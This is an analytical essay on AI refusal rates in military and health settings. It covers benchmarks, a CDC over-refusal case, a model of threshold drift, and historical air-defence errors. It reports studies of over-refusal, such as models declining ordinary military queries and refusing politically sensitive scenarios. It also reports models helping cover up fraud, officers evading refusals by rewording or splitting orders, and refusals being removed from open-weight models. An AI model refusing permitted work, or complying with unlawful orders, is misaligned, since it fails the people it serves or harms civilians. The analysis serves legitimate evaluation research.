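The figures for Opus 5 include prompts that a separate filter blocked. The harmless and harmful prompts come from different tests, so d' is useful for comparing models, but a single model's d' means little on its own.

Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones about equally well. Haiku refuses nearly five times as many harmless prompts and complies with far fewer harmful ones, so the main difference between them is their threshold for refusing. Gupta and Tanwisuth found much larger differences in the ability to distinguish prompts (d') among 13 models, so the threshold may not be the main difference between other models or on other prompts.

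The progress on XSTest looks more like models getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Haiku refuses under 2 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts and 98 per cent of the harmful ones, and no refusal threshold could produce that result if the model often confused the two. But XSTest has been public for three years, and developers may have trained their models on similar prompts. Models have probably learned that killing a computer process is harmless without becoming nearly as good at harder cases.

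### Judging the answer instead of the request

GPT-5.6 sol has the lowest d' in the table, but the figure is probably too low because it counts every harmful request the model did not refuse as a failure, even if its answer was harmless.

OpenAI has trained models with a method called safe completions since it introduced GPT-5 in 2025. Earlier training taught models to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which works badly when a fireworks technician and a bomber could ask the same question about igniting explosives. The newer method scores the model's answer instead. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, with heavier penalties for worse breaches, and otherwise rewards usefulness. The model can then explain the general principle and leave out the dangerous details.

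A partial answer does less harm than full compliance and gives more help than a refusal, so giving partial answers can reduce the damage from both wrongly complying and wrongly refusing, without making the model better at guessing who is asking. It also makes refusal rates a poor measure of safety, so testers have to read the answers.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models refuse harmful requests about national security and public safety while still answering harmless ones. Scale AI, a company, and South Korea's AI safety institute built the benchmark, which has 1,235 harmful requests. Each has up to seven yes-or-no checks on what the answer reveals, such as a method of attack or the location of a secret site, and more dangerous disclosures count for more. Each harmful request is also paired with a harmless one that has similar keywords, so a model cannot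 score well on both by refusing everything or answering everything.

Lee and colleagues found that models gave less harmful answers when the same request came in Korean. Translating a request doesn't change its purpose, so the models were partly reacting to something irrelevant. But language alone doesn't explain the effect, which shrank for closed models and reversed for open-source ones when the researchers removed the deceptive wording around the requests.

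For a military user, a partial answer may be little better than a refusal. An officer who asks how a particular roadside bomb works, in order to disarm it, needs the details that a safe completion would leave out.

### Two military tests that seem to disagree

In March 2026, FitzGerald and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI published the first test of how often models refuse military queries. US Army veterans, mainly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without help from AI. The queries had to be realistic and common, but also ones that a model might treat as unsafe. Of the 31 public models tested, DeepSeek R1 answered the most queries (66.7 per cent) and GPT-5 Nano the fewest (1.5 per cent). The median model answered 28.5 per cent, and only three answered more than half.

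Models from the same company differed widely, as did two modes of the same model. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58 per cent of the queries when it replied directly and 17 per cent when it reasoned first. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39 per cent, refused 45 per cent and deflected 13 per cent.

The count may miss some refusals. EdgeRunner's software searches each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a judge model reads only the replies that contain one. Jordan found that a similar search counted 7 per cent of Opus 5's replies to a large set of prompts as refusals, while judges who read the replies counted 11.5 per cent. The figures differed because the model often declines in a conversational way. If other models do the same, EdgeRunner's software would have counted some of their refusals as answers.

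Two months later, researchers at Virginia Tech presented *ARMOR 2025*, which reported very different results. They tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The model that refused most often declined nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Together, the models refused 33 times in nearly 11,000 attempts, and some of those refusals may have been formatting mistakes, because the researchers counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal.

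EdgeRunner's veterans looked for queries that a model was likely to refuse, while the Virginia Tech researchers went through their questions by hand to keep out violence, so that a refusal would not just reflect a filter reacting to a word. A typical Virginia Tech question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks which of three statements gives the legal limit on it. The answer is in the manual, and the model can give it without helping anyone carry out an attack.

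Two models' results show how much refusal rates can depend on the test. GPT-5 Mini refused none of the questions in *ARMOR 2025* but answered only 3.5 per cent of EdgeRunner's. DeepSeek R1 had the second-highest refusal rate on the first test and the highest answer rate on the second. A commander therefore cannot use either test to estimate how many requests a model would refuse in an ordinary week. That estimate would require a random sample of what staff actually ask.

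EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the result, because high refusal rates in general-purpose models help the case for its own military models, which it wants to train until they never refuse. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and using a different judge model changed the classification of fewer than 2 per cent of replies. But the company's own veterans decided which queries were legitimate. The company also found that it could remove most refusals from an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, with a small loss in the model's other skills.

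### What the military tests leave out

Like EdgeRunner's test, *ARMOR 2025* gives its best refusal score to a model that never refuses. EdgeRunner filtered requests for illegal activities out of one of its two additional, machine-written sets of queries. That is sensible for a test of over-refusal, but a model would not lose points for agreeing to plan the shooting of prisoners.

*From Rogue to Safe AI* reports refusal rates only for unlawful requests, ranging from 88.8 per cent (Mistral Large) to 100 per cent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). It includes lawful counterparts to some of these requests, such as a question about how troops can make themselves easy to distinguish from civilians, but gives no refusal rates for them.

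Combining two one-sided tests does not show whether a model can tell lawful orders from unlawful ones. GPT-4o refused almost nothing in *ARMOR 2025* and 98.8 per cent of the unlawful requests in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, but almost any system could tell the two sets apart. One consists of exam questions, and the other includes a request for the best way to terrorise a population into submission. In a real war, a commander can disguise an unlawful order as a lawful one. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) makes a related criticism, that refusing explicit violations may not be enough to show legal risk in conflicts full of unclear cases.

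A civilian experiment gives a rough idea of how some of the models EdgeRunner tested treat unlawful instructions. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) asked models acting as company agents to help cover up fraud and violence for profit. GPT-5.2, which had answered only 4 per cent of EdgeRunner's queries, always refused. Grok 4, which had answered 42 per cent, refused half the time. These results fit the idea that the two models differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing. But two models are weak evidence, and covering up a crime is very different from misjudging a strike.

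In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on something closer to military decisions. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Judge models then assessed the answers using checklists written by military lawyers. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent of the scenarios and recommended something lawful in 92 per cent of the situations where the law set a limit. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent and scored 88.5 per cent on lawfulness. Llama 3.2, which is small enough to run on a laptop, refused 1.5 per cent and scored 31 per cent.

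In Li and colleagues' results, the three models that refused most had the three highest legal scores, and the three that refused least had the three lowest. This does not quite support their conclusion that refusals are "completely decoupled" from legal compliance. The most likely reason for the pattern is that large commercial models get more training of every kind, which makes them both more cautious and better at law. Within each group of three, however, the models that refused more did not consistently score higher, so a refusal rate is still a poor guide to which of two similar models knows the law better.

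The better evidence is that all the closed models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union. The models must have recognised at least some of the conflicts without the names. A model that refuses because a war is politically sensitive is not judging legality.

The violations had a different cause. Models that mentioned the relevant legal limit more often also broke it less often, which suggests that most violations happened because the model did not notice that the law applied. Training a model to refuse more readily would not help much, because a model that has not recognised a building as a hospital would not know to refuse an order to bomb it.

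The study does not separate right refusals from wrong ones. It also tests how the model gives advice, whereas a test of refusal would give the model an order. To measure both wrongful refusal and wrongful obedience, researchers could write pairs of strike orders, modeled on the pairs that Lee and colleagues use. The two orders in each pair would differ in one fact, such as whether a family has moved into the targeted house, and military lawyers would agree beforehand on which orders the model should refuse.

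### Refusals at a health agency

The lawsuit over the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic revealed a case of over-refusal in government. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

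The court's account does not include the subject of the prompts, but dangerous pathogens are an obvious possibility. Biology is also where researchers have done the most to measure both errors. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models identical prompts about biological research, and refusal rates ran from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent. It also included 15 prompts that a model ought to refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on dangerous queries and found nearly as wide a range, from under 10 per cent refused to almost all. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half.

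*RefusalBench* found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for models reached through Anthropic's service, and it attributes this mostly to how users reach the model rather than to the model itself. Jordan found something similar in a wider set of 7,664 prompts. A filter stopped Opus 5 on 794 of them and the model itself refused another 790, so about half of what a user would see as the model's refusals came from the filter, which is separate software.

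This makes the CDC's problem look easier to fix than retraining a model, and it limits what tests of public models can show about military ones. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's commercial Claude has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a monitor that records risk scores and cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new model before use, with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its behaviour with earlier results and human answers. Those tests might well show how often the military version refuses, but the Pentagon has not published them.

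The CDC case is a single incident, and the order gives no count of refused prompts and mentions no harm. Somebody had time to notice the wrongful refusals, complain to the supplier, and get a version that suited the work, which a crew under attack could not do.

### From text to weapons

Most of these results concern models answering typed questions. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another, because a program that summarises intelligence and one that steers a drone have different faults. Refusal rates measured on typed questions may likewise not apply to other kinds of military AI.

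Language models often react to the wording of a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a student competition in defending computer networks. Models refused requests that contained security-related terms 2.72 times as often as requests that meant the same in neutral language. An order to a weapon might be only a set of coordinates and a time, with no words that would trigger a refusal. A model that refuses too often in conversation could therefore be too obedient in a weapon, because the signs of illegality would be in the video feed rather than the order.

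A model may also reason well about a rule and still not act on its reasoning. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75 per cent of the time. In most cases they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but they usually still declined to help. The same gap between reasoning and action that made these models refuse too often might lead a model in a weapon to describe correctly why a strike looks unlawful and then release the bomb because an officer told it to.

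Hardware adds another difficulty, because a drone that loses its radio link needs a model small enough to run on board. Engineers often compress such models by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed three small models from 16 bits per number to 4, legal compliance fell from 31–39 per cent to 7–15 per cent. Even the compressed models took about 20 seconds per decision on a gaming laptop, while the researchers considered five seconds a realistic limit for combat. Small models will improve, but a refusal rate measured on a large model in a data centre is weak evidence of how a compressed one would behave in the field.

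Safe completions also have no close equivalent once a weapon is ready to fire. A chatbot can explain only part of a dangerous process, but a missile battery either launches or doesn't. A planning tool has more options, since it can suggest a smaller bomb or a later strike.

The results for text therefore apply best to decision aids, where staff type requests much like those in the tests and a person still decides whether to attack. Even there, a military would have to test the version it uses on its own mix of requests, including enough unlawful ones to find out what the model fails to refuse.

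## Which errors are noticed, who is blamed, and how thresholds drift

A military may choose its refusal threshold carefully, but it will keep adjusting the system in response to the errors people notice. A commander notices at once when a system refuses an order. When a system carries out an unlawful strike, the people who know most about the harm may be dead or in enemy territory, and the officer who gave the order has little reason to report it. If complaints about refusals arrive every week and reports of unlawful strikes rarely do, the people who tune the system will probably make it more compliant, even if none of them wants more unlawful strikes.

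### A small model of the drift

Suppose 90 per cent of wrongful refusals are noticed but only 20 per cent of wrongful compliances, and officials set the threshold to minimise the harm they can see. If a wrongful compliance is actually ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal, it adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of visible harm on average, while a wrongful refusal adds 0.9. A wrongful compliance then appears only about 2.2 times as bad (2/0.9), and the threshold formula gives 31 per cent instead of 9 per cent.

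In the earlier example of 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful, a system with a d' of 2 would now wrongly refuse about five lawful orders, down from 36, but it would stop only six unlawful orders, down from 12. Officials would think they had improved the system because visible harm falls from about 49 units to 33, even though real harm rises from 119 units to 147.

The threshold settles at 31 per cent as long as the two detection rates stay the same. Only their ratio matters, so officials who noticed a fifth of each type of error would still choose the right threshold. The table shows other combinations.

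| Wrongful refusals noticed | Wrongful compliances noticed | Apparent cost ratio | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10 | 9% |
| 90% | 20% | 2.2 | 31% |
| 90% | 10% | 1.1 | 47% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 | 5% |

### How often harm to civilians comes to light

These detection rates are invented. The high rate for refusals is based mostly on common sense and on episodes like the one at the CDC. For unlawful strikes, the most relevant evidence is about how militaries count and investigate civilian casualties.

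Just Security's *Why the US Military Needs to Rethink How It Investigates Civilian Harm* compares two counts from the first two years of the American-led campaign against Islamic State. The official estimate was 152 civilian deaths, while the monitoring group Airwars put civilian casualties at 1,500 or more. If Airwars was right, the official count included about a tenth of the harm, and a detection rate of 10 per cent would move the model's threshold to 47 per cent. But many of those casualties may have come from lawful attacks, so the comparison is only a rough guide to how many unlawful attacks go unnoticed. The Pentagon also objects that outside groups lack its operational data and intelligence.

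Investigations have often been cursory. *In Search of Answers*, a study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, analysed 228 American investigations in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between 2002 and 2015. Investigators inspected the site in only 16 per cent of the cases, The Intercept (2020) reported. According to The Nation (2024), the study found that most incidents were never investigated, and that investigators interviewed American military witnesses but almost entirely ignored survivors and relatives. Mahanty, who worked on the subject for CIVIC, points out that the military has nevertheless carried out thousands of assessments and administrative investigations, many of which the public never heard about.

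The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) gives the latest official figures. By February 2026 the military had concluded that three strikes in Yemen in 2025 had more likely than not harmed civilians, and it was still assessing 15 other incidents there. Nobody visited the sites or interviewed witnesses in the three completed cases, because the area was contested. The report puts the dead at 153, but for one strike its table lists 68 killed and 47 injured, while its text lists 47 killed and 68 injured. In Africa, the military upheld one of six reports of civilian harm, rejected two and left three open.

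Some findings also come very late. The same report adds eight deaths from an operation in Iraq in January 2018 and the death of a teenager in Somalia that April, which the military acknowledged only after civil society groups supplied new information. Engineers might replace an AI system several times before such a finding arrived.

Even an upheld report does not show that a strike was unlawful. The Pentagon's instruction lists six purposes for these assessments, including learning from mistakes and acknowledging harm, but none is to decide whether the attack broke the law. Suspected misconduct goes to a separate investigation. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) reported that none of the records the Pentagon provided included a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action. Either nearly all of those strikes were lawful, or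 the assessors rarely examined their legality. A military that counted only official findings of illegality would record almost no wrongful compliance, and under the model its system would come to refuse hardly any orders.

Reviewers' assumptions may also hide some errors. In five studies, Danielson (2024) found evidence that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. The studies concern decisions to strike, but a reviewer who made the same assumption about an unidentified dead civilian would record the person as a fighter.

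### What nobody learns from a refusal

When a system refuses to bomb a house, nobody finds out what the strike would have done, so a commander who thought the order was lawful will probably go on thinking so. In the example with a cost ratio of 10, commanders might complain about all 47 refusals, even though about 12 are correct.

The drift gets worse if officials treat every refusal they hear about as a mistake. Refusing then appears to cause 0.9 units of harm whether or not the order was lawful, while obeying an order that is unlawful with probability p appears to cause 0.2 × 10 × p, or 2p. Refusing therefore appears less harmful only when p is above 45 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when officials can tell which refusals were wrong.

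Engineers could build the same mistake into the next version of the system if they train it on users' complaints. The officers whose orders the system refused would in effect be labelling the training data, and each version would be a little less likely to refuse orders like theirs.

A force can learn more about whether a refusal was correct by watching the target afterward. If a drone circles the house for another day, it may film children in the yard or men loading rockets. This uses flying hours that commanders will want for other missions, and although it can show who was in the house, it can't show whom they would have gone on to kill. The evidence is also lopsided, because a spared fighter who attacks the next week makes the refusal look foolish, but no comparable event follows when the refusal spared a family.

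### Whom people blame

Officials also guard against the error they expect to be blamed for, regardless of how often it happens. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge harm caused by an action more severely than the same harm caused by a failure to act, which is called omission bias. *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* reports that this is mainly because people see someone who acts as more of a cause of the harm than someone who fails to prevent it. On its own, omission bias would make officials more afraid of a wrongful strike than of a missed one and push the threshold towards refusal.

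An order to attack seems to change this. *AI in the Sky* (Bertram Malle, Stella Magar and Matthias Scheutz, 2019) reports three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would endanger a child, while cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Depending on the version, a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI made the decision. More than 80 per cent of the people willing to judge the case thought the missile should be launched, whoever was deciding.

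According to the summary in *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), participants blamed the human pilot more for disobeying the order than for following it, but blamed the AI equally for either choice. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying. Malle and colleagues suggest that people think the chain of command justifies a pilot's obedience and makes disobedience a violation, but see an AI as less bound by it. The difference shrank when the pilot and the AI were free to decide for themselves.

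The surveys have limits as a guide to military AI. About 28 per cent of respondents were not comfortable making moral judgments about the AI, and about half were not comfortable making them about the drone. A strike that endangers one child may be lawful, so the results concern blame for refusing an order that most people thought right, not a criminal one.

People prefer disobedience when they disapprove of the order. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues ran four experiments in which 2,150 participants read about a doctor ordering a nurse to forcibly medicate a patient. Participants approved more of nurses who disobeyed, whether human or robot. They were more forgiving of a human who carried out the order than of a robot that did. The preference for disobedience held when the patient later died and when a machine gave the order.

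Studies based on the trolley problem agree less well. Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, found that people blamed robots more for doing nothing and humans more for acting. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* describes earlier work in which people blamed robots almost equally for acting and for doing nothing, and a study by Komatsu and colleagues that found no difference between robots and humans. But another Komatsu study, from 2021, found that Japanese participants judged a robot more harshly than a human for failing to act. If that pattern extends to weapons, omission bias protects a machine that lets an attack through less than it protects a soldier who does the same.

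In the experiments reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. Participants treated humans and machines alike, blaming whichever had broken a norm. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. After an unlawful strike, a commander might therefore escape some blame by pointing to a system that raised no objection, and the supplier might do the same by pointing to the commander.

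*Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021) reports that people blamed a robot less when its decision led to harm than when it did not, although they tended to blame humans more for worse outcomes. If this held for weapons, the strikes that killed the most people would put the least pressure on a supplier to change its system. One experiment is weak support for such an odd conclusion, especially since other findings on blame for machines conflict.

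All these participants read short stories about strangers, whereas the people who tune a military system work with the commanders it refuses and may never meet anyone its strikes have harmed. Researchers could test how much this difference matters by repeating the surveys with officers and procurement staff.

### When publicity tightens the rules

Public anger about civilian deaths can instead push a force toward restraint. On 4 May 2009, American aircraft bombed the village of Garani in Afghanistan's Farah province during a long firefight. Counts of civilian deaths ranged from at least 26 to about 140, the Afghan government's figure. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), US Central Command concluded that the strikes were lawful but recommended making the avoidance of civilian casualties a fundamental part of success.

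Two months later General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander in Afghanistan, issued a directive limiting air strikes on homes. If Taliban fighters took cover in a residential compound, for example, troops could now break off and wait instead of calling in aircraft, though they could still defend themselves (Garamone, 2009, *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*). McChrystal warned against "winning tactical victories, but suffering strategic defeats" by killing civilians.

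By their own count, coalition forces killed 19 civilians over the next eight weeks, compared with 151 in roughly the same period of 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New U.S. tactics said to reduce Afghan civilian deaths* (2009). A spokesman estimated that aircraft had supported troops in 30 to 40 per cent of major clashes before the directive and about 10 per cent afterwards. The United Nations could not corroborate the casualty figures, and eight weeks is a short time in a long war. Western troops also suffered some of their heaviest losses in those weeks, which military spokesmen attributed to a troop build-up and a new offensive.

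In this case, the uncounted errors were missed lawful attacks. The directive told commanders to give up many lawful strikes rather than get better at recognising unlawful ones, and no published figure shows how many of the fighters they left alone went on to kill someone.

Some troops then became more cautious than the directive required. The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes* reported that US officials thought some had avoided calling in air power even when it was appropriate. When General David Petraeus replaced the directive in August 2010, he forbade subordinates to "further restrict this guidance without my approval", according to ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010). He kept strict limits on strikes where commanders could not tell whether civilians were present.

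So a threshold may swing back and forth instead of settling at the model's value. Suppose a notorious strike leads officials to treat wrongful compliance as 50 times as bad as wrongful refusal. The threshold falls to 2 per cent, complaints about refusals increase, and officials raise it again once the public is paying less attention.

Publicity does not always have this effect. The Minab school strike of 2026 killed more people than even the Afghan government counted at Garani, but four months later the Pentagon had not released its findings. McChrystal believed the war depended on the support of the Afghan population, so civilian deaths threatened his own mission. A military bombing a country from a distance may feel much less of that pressure.

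### Quiet refusals and workarounds

A refusal may also go unnoticed. Language models sometimes deflect military queries instead of openly refusing them, and a decision aid can leave a target off a list without the commander seeing any refusal to complain about. If only a tenth of wrongful refusals are noticed, compared with a fifth of wrongful compliances, the model gives a threshold of 5 per cent, and the system drifts towards refusing too much. The claim that tuning favours compliance is therefore strongest for systems that refuse openly, such as a weapon that aborts an attack in front of its crew.

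People who notice a refusal may look for a way around it. Feaver calls this the "paradox of control" in nuclear command, where tighter restrictions by senior leaders give subordinates a stronger incentive to find workarounds. Reviews of nuclear command found problems with rules and people more often than with equipment.

An officer could get around an AI's refusal by rewording the order, splitting it into harmless-looking steps or asking a different model. Staff would learn these methods mainly to get lawful orders through, but they would also work for unlawful ones. The effective threshold for refusal would then rise even though nobody had changed a setting. Officials who saw fewer refusals might conclude that the system had become more accurate. Troops in Afghanistan did the opposite and added their own restrictions to their instructions, so a commander can think a rule is either stricter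 or looser in practice than it is.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to log each refusal with the order, the evidence and the system's reasons, so that a reviewer can tell wrongful refusals from correct ones without relying on the commander's complaint. But logging only refusals would preserve the bias, because the log would omit wrongful compliance. The system should also record any answer it leaves vague and its estimate for each order it obeys, much as Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores. A Senate bill would create a repository of AI incidents, but it could include only those that somebody reports.

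Reviewers can look for unreported errors by checking a sample of obeyed orders as well as refused ones. In the example where the threshold has drifted to 31 per cent, about 989 orders go ahead, of which 14 are unlawful. A random sample of 100 obeyed orders would contain one or two of the 14 on average, and would have more than a one in five chance of containing none. If reviewers instead check the 100 obeyed orders that the system rated most suspicious, they should find about nine of the 14. They still need some random checks, because the suspicious sample would miss any unlawful order that the system rated as harmless.

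The reviewers must also be able to find out what happened. The Pentagon already bars units from assessing incidents they were directly involved in, but independence helps less if nobody visits the site or talks to survivors. Testing the system on invented orders partly avoids the problem, but it covers only the kinds of orders the testers think of.

If officials can estimate the detection rates, they can correct for them. If a fifth of wrongful compliances and 90 per cent of wrongful refusals are detected, each known wrongful compliance should count as five and each known wrongful refusal as about 1.1. This brings the apparent ratio of 2.2 back to 10. The estimate may be badly wrong, but making no correction amounts to assuming that both errors are equally easy to find.

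Before the system enters service, officials can also set a ratio for how much wrongful compliance matters relative to wrongful refusal, and require a written reason for changing it. A new commander who wanted fewer refusals would then have to argue either that the system was misjudging orders or that wrongful compliance mattered less than the military had said. The rule would have to cover changes to prompts, filters and model versions, since any of these can move the threshold without anyone mentioning the ratio. Reviews on fixed dates would let officials correct the original ratio if it was wrong, without reacting to whichever error had last made the news.

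All of this depends on an institution that keeps looking for wrongful compliance, the less visible error. CIVIC cites a RAND report that found the Pentagon had not fully carried out most recommendations from a 2018 Joint Staff review. Later criticism of the Pentagon's investigations led to what *Towards Accountability* (2024) calls an unprecedented cabinet-level commitment to improve, but Hegseth then gutted the resulting programme. Commanders will complain about refusals with or without such a programme, so cutting it mainly removes evidence of wrongful compliance.

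## How the balance differs for defensive, offensive and nuclear missions

A military that writes down a cost ratio before an AI system enters service will probably need different ratios for different missions. If the AI in a missile battery wrongly refuses an order, people may die within a minute, whereas planning software that wrongly rejects a target for next week may delay the staff by only an afternoon.

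### What changes from mission to mission

The costs in the threshold formula depend mainly on who dies in each error, how many die, and how soon the force will get another chance. They also depend on whether the error can be reversed. A missile strike can't be undone, but an officer with enough time can overrule a mistaken refusal.

The share of orders likely to be unlawful affects how much evidence the system needs before it refuses one. The time available and the chance of reaching a human affect whether it can defer to one.

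### Two ships in the Persian Gulf

During the Iran-Iraq War, two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite errors. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate USS Stark fired no weapons when an Iraqi fighter launched two missiles at it, killing 37 of the crew.

The rules of engagement, quoted in the inquiry report released by the US Navy (2018), allowed the crew to defend themselves: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Another American ship had been reporting that the fighter was flying the pattern of an attack on shipping, but the officer in charge of the Stark's control room assumed that it would fly past. When the fighter was 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send the standard radio warning, and the officer answered, "No, wait." Two minutes later the fighter turned towards the Stark, and nobody in the control room noticed. The crew sent their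 first warning about a minute after the fighter launched its first missile.

After the attack, American commanders in the Gulf received revised rules, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all of the about 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the flight second by second. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airfield that Iran's military also used. The crew briefly picked up an identification signal that they associated with Iranian F-14s, and they labelled the airliner an F-14. The signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner did not answer repeated radio warnings. Captain Will Rogers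 held fire when it came within 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. An operator then began reporting that the airliner was descending towards the ship, although his own screen would have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers passed this on without checking the screen in front of him, and Rogers had less than a minute to decide.

The senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that a correct report would have settled the question, because an aircraft at the airliner's true height could still have attacked. Crowe also pointed out that an attacker might disguise itself with a civilian identification signal. This weakens Grimal and Pollard's suggestion that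 a machine could have saved the airliner by detecting its signal, though a machine that also read the altitude correctly would have detected two signs that the aircraft might not be hostile.

Neither crew was deciding whether to obey an order, but the two cases still suggest how much harm each error can do. If wrongly holding fire leads to 37 deaths and wrongly firing leads to 290, then under the threshold formula a crew should hold fire when the chance that the aircraft is an airliner exceeds 37/327, or about 11 per cent. If a hit on the ship would kill 300 sailors instead of 37, the threshold rises to 51 per cent. Rogers might have fired under either threshold, since his crew had told him that the aircraft was a fighter. The ship's radar data were accurate, so the best remedy was to report them correctly to the captain, which would have made both errors less likely.

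### Why refusing an interception is costly

Defenders have seconds or minutes to decide how to respond to an incoming missile, and they may not get a second shot. The people it threatens may have given up other protection because they rely on the missile defence battery. This is why Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, used missile defence as an example in the dispute with Anthropic.

Orders to intercept missiles are also rarely unlawful, because nobody is on board a missile. Suppose one such order in 10,000 is really aimed at an airliner, and the death tolls from wrongly refusing and wrongly obeying are those of the Stark and the Vincennes. The evidence would have to multiply the initial odds that the order is unlawful by nearly 1,300 before the system should refuse, compared with 4.9 in the earlier example of 1,000 mixed orders.

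The Vincennes had a different problem, because it was firing at an unidentified aircraft in busy airspace. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one of the region's air traffic centres in one week that July. A system that treated every approaching object as a probable missile would fire far too readily there. Air defence therefore covers two tasks that need different amounts of evidence, and the system must first work out which one it faces.

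### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. It had misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, probably with success every time. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one for every 20,000 sorties. Because real targets were so rare, those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American units.

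The board also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic mode of operation. That mode suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but the crews in Iraq faced a few missiles among thousands of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

More control would not have helped much without better training. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that earlier tests had revealed Patriot's tendency to misclassify aircraft, but the information never reached the crews' training. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system without question. A crew trained this way would probably also accept a refusal without question, so adding a refusal function might not reduce blind trust in the system.

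A useful refusal function would need information that the classification software had not already used, such as flight plans or the corridors that friendly aircraft follow home.

### What the word "defensive" leaves out

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriots all believed they were defending themselves or others. A defensive purpose affects whether a force may use violence at all, but it doesn't help a crew identify what is on the radar screen.

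Commanders can also stretch the word "defensive". Destroying a rocket in flight is defensive, and many accounts also treat bombing the launcher before it fires as defensive. But the launcher may stand beside a block of flats. If a system were less likely to refuse orders labelled defensive, officers would soon learn to add the label. It is safer to base the threshold for refusal on facts the system can check itself, such as whether the target is already in flight and where it is heading.

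### Planned strikes and fleeting targets

In an offensive mission the attacker chooses the target, and usually the time. A staff may spend days preparing to bomb a bridge, so if planning software flags the attack as possibly unlawful, it can send the file to a lawyer without losing the target. But a mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, which may leave no time for legal review.

The deferral rule shows how much this matters. As before, suppose that a wrongful refusal carries a loss of 1 and a wrongful compliance a loss of 10, that 20 in 1,000 orders are unlawful, and that d' is 2. Suppose also that deferring a planned strike carries a loss of 0.05, mostly in staff time, and that deferring a strike on a fleeting target carries a loss of 0.8, because the target will probably escape.

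| | Planned strike | Fleeting target |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of illegality at which the system defers | 0.5% to 95% | 8% to 20% |
| Orders deferred, of 1,000 | 394 | 34 |
| Unlawful orders among those deferred, of 20 | 19 | 4 |
| Unlawful orders obeyed without review | 1 | 8 |

For planned strikes, a person sees nearly every unlawful order before anyone carries it out. This requires lawyers to review two orders in five, which a headquarters might manage over several days. For fleeting targets, the same software has to decide almost every case alone, and it lets eight unlawful orders through and refuses 12 lawful ones outright.

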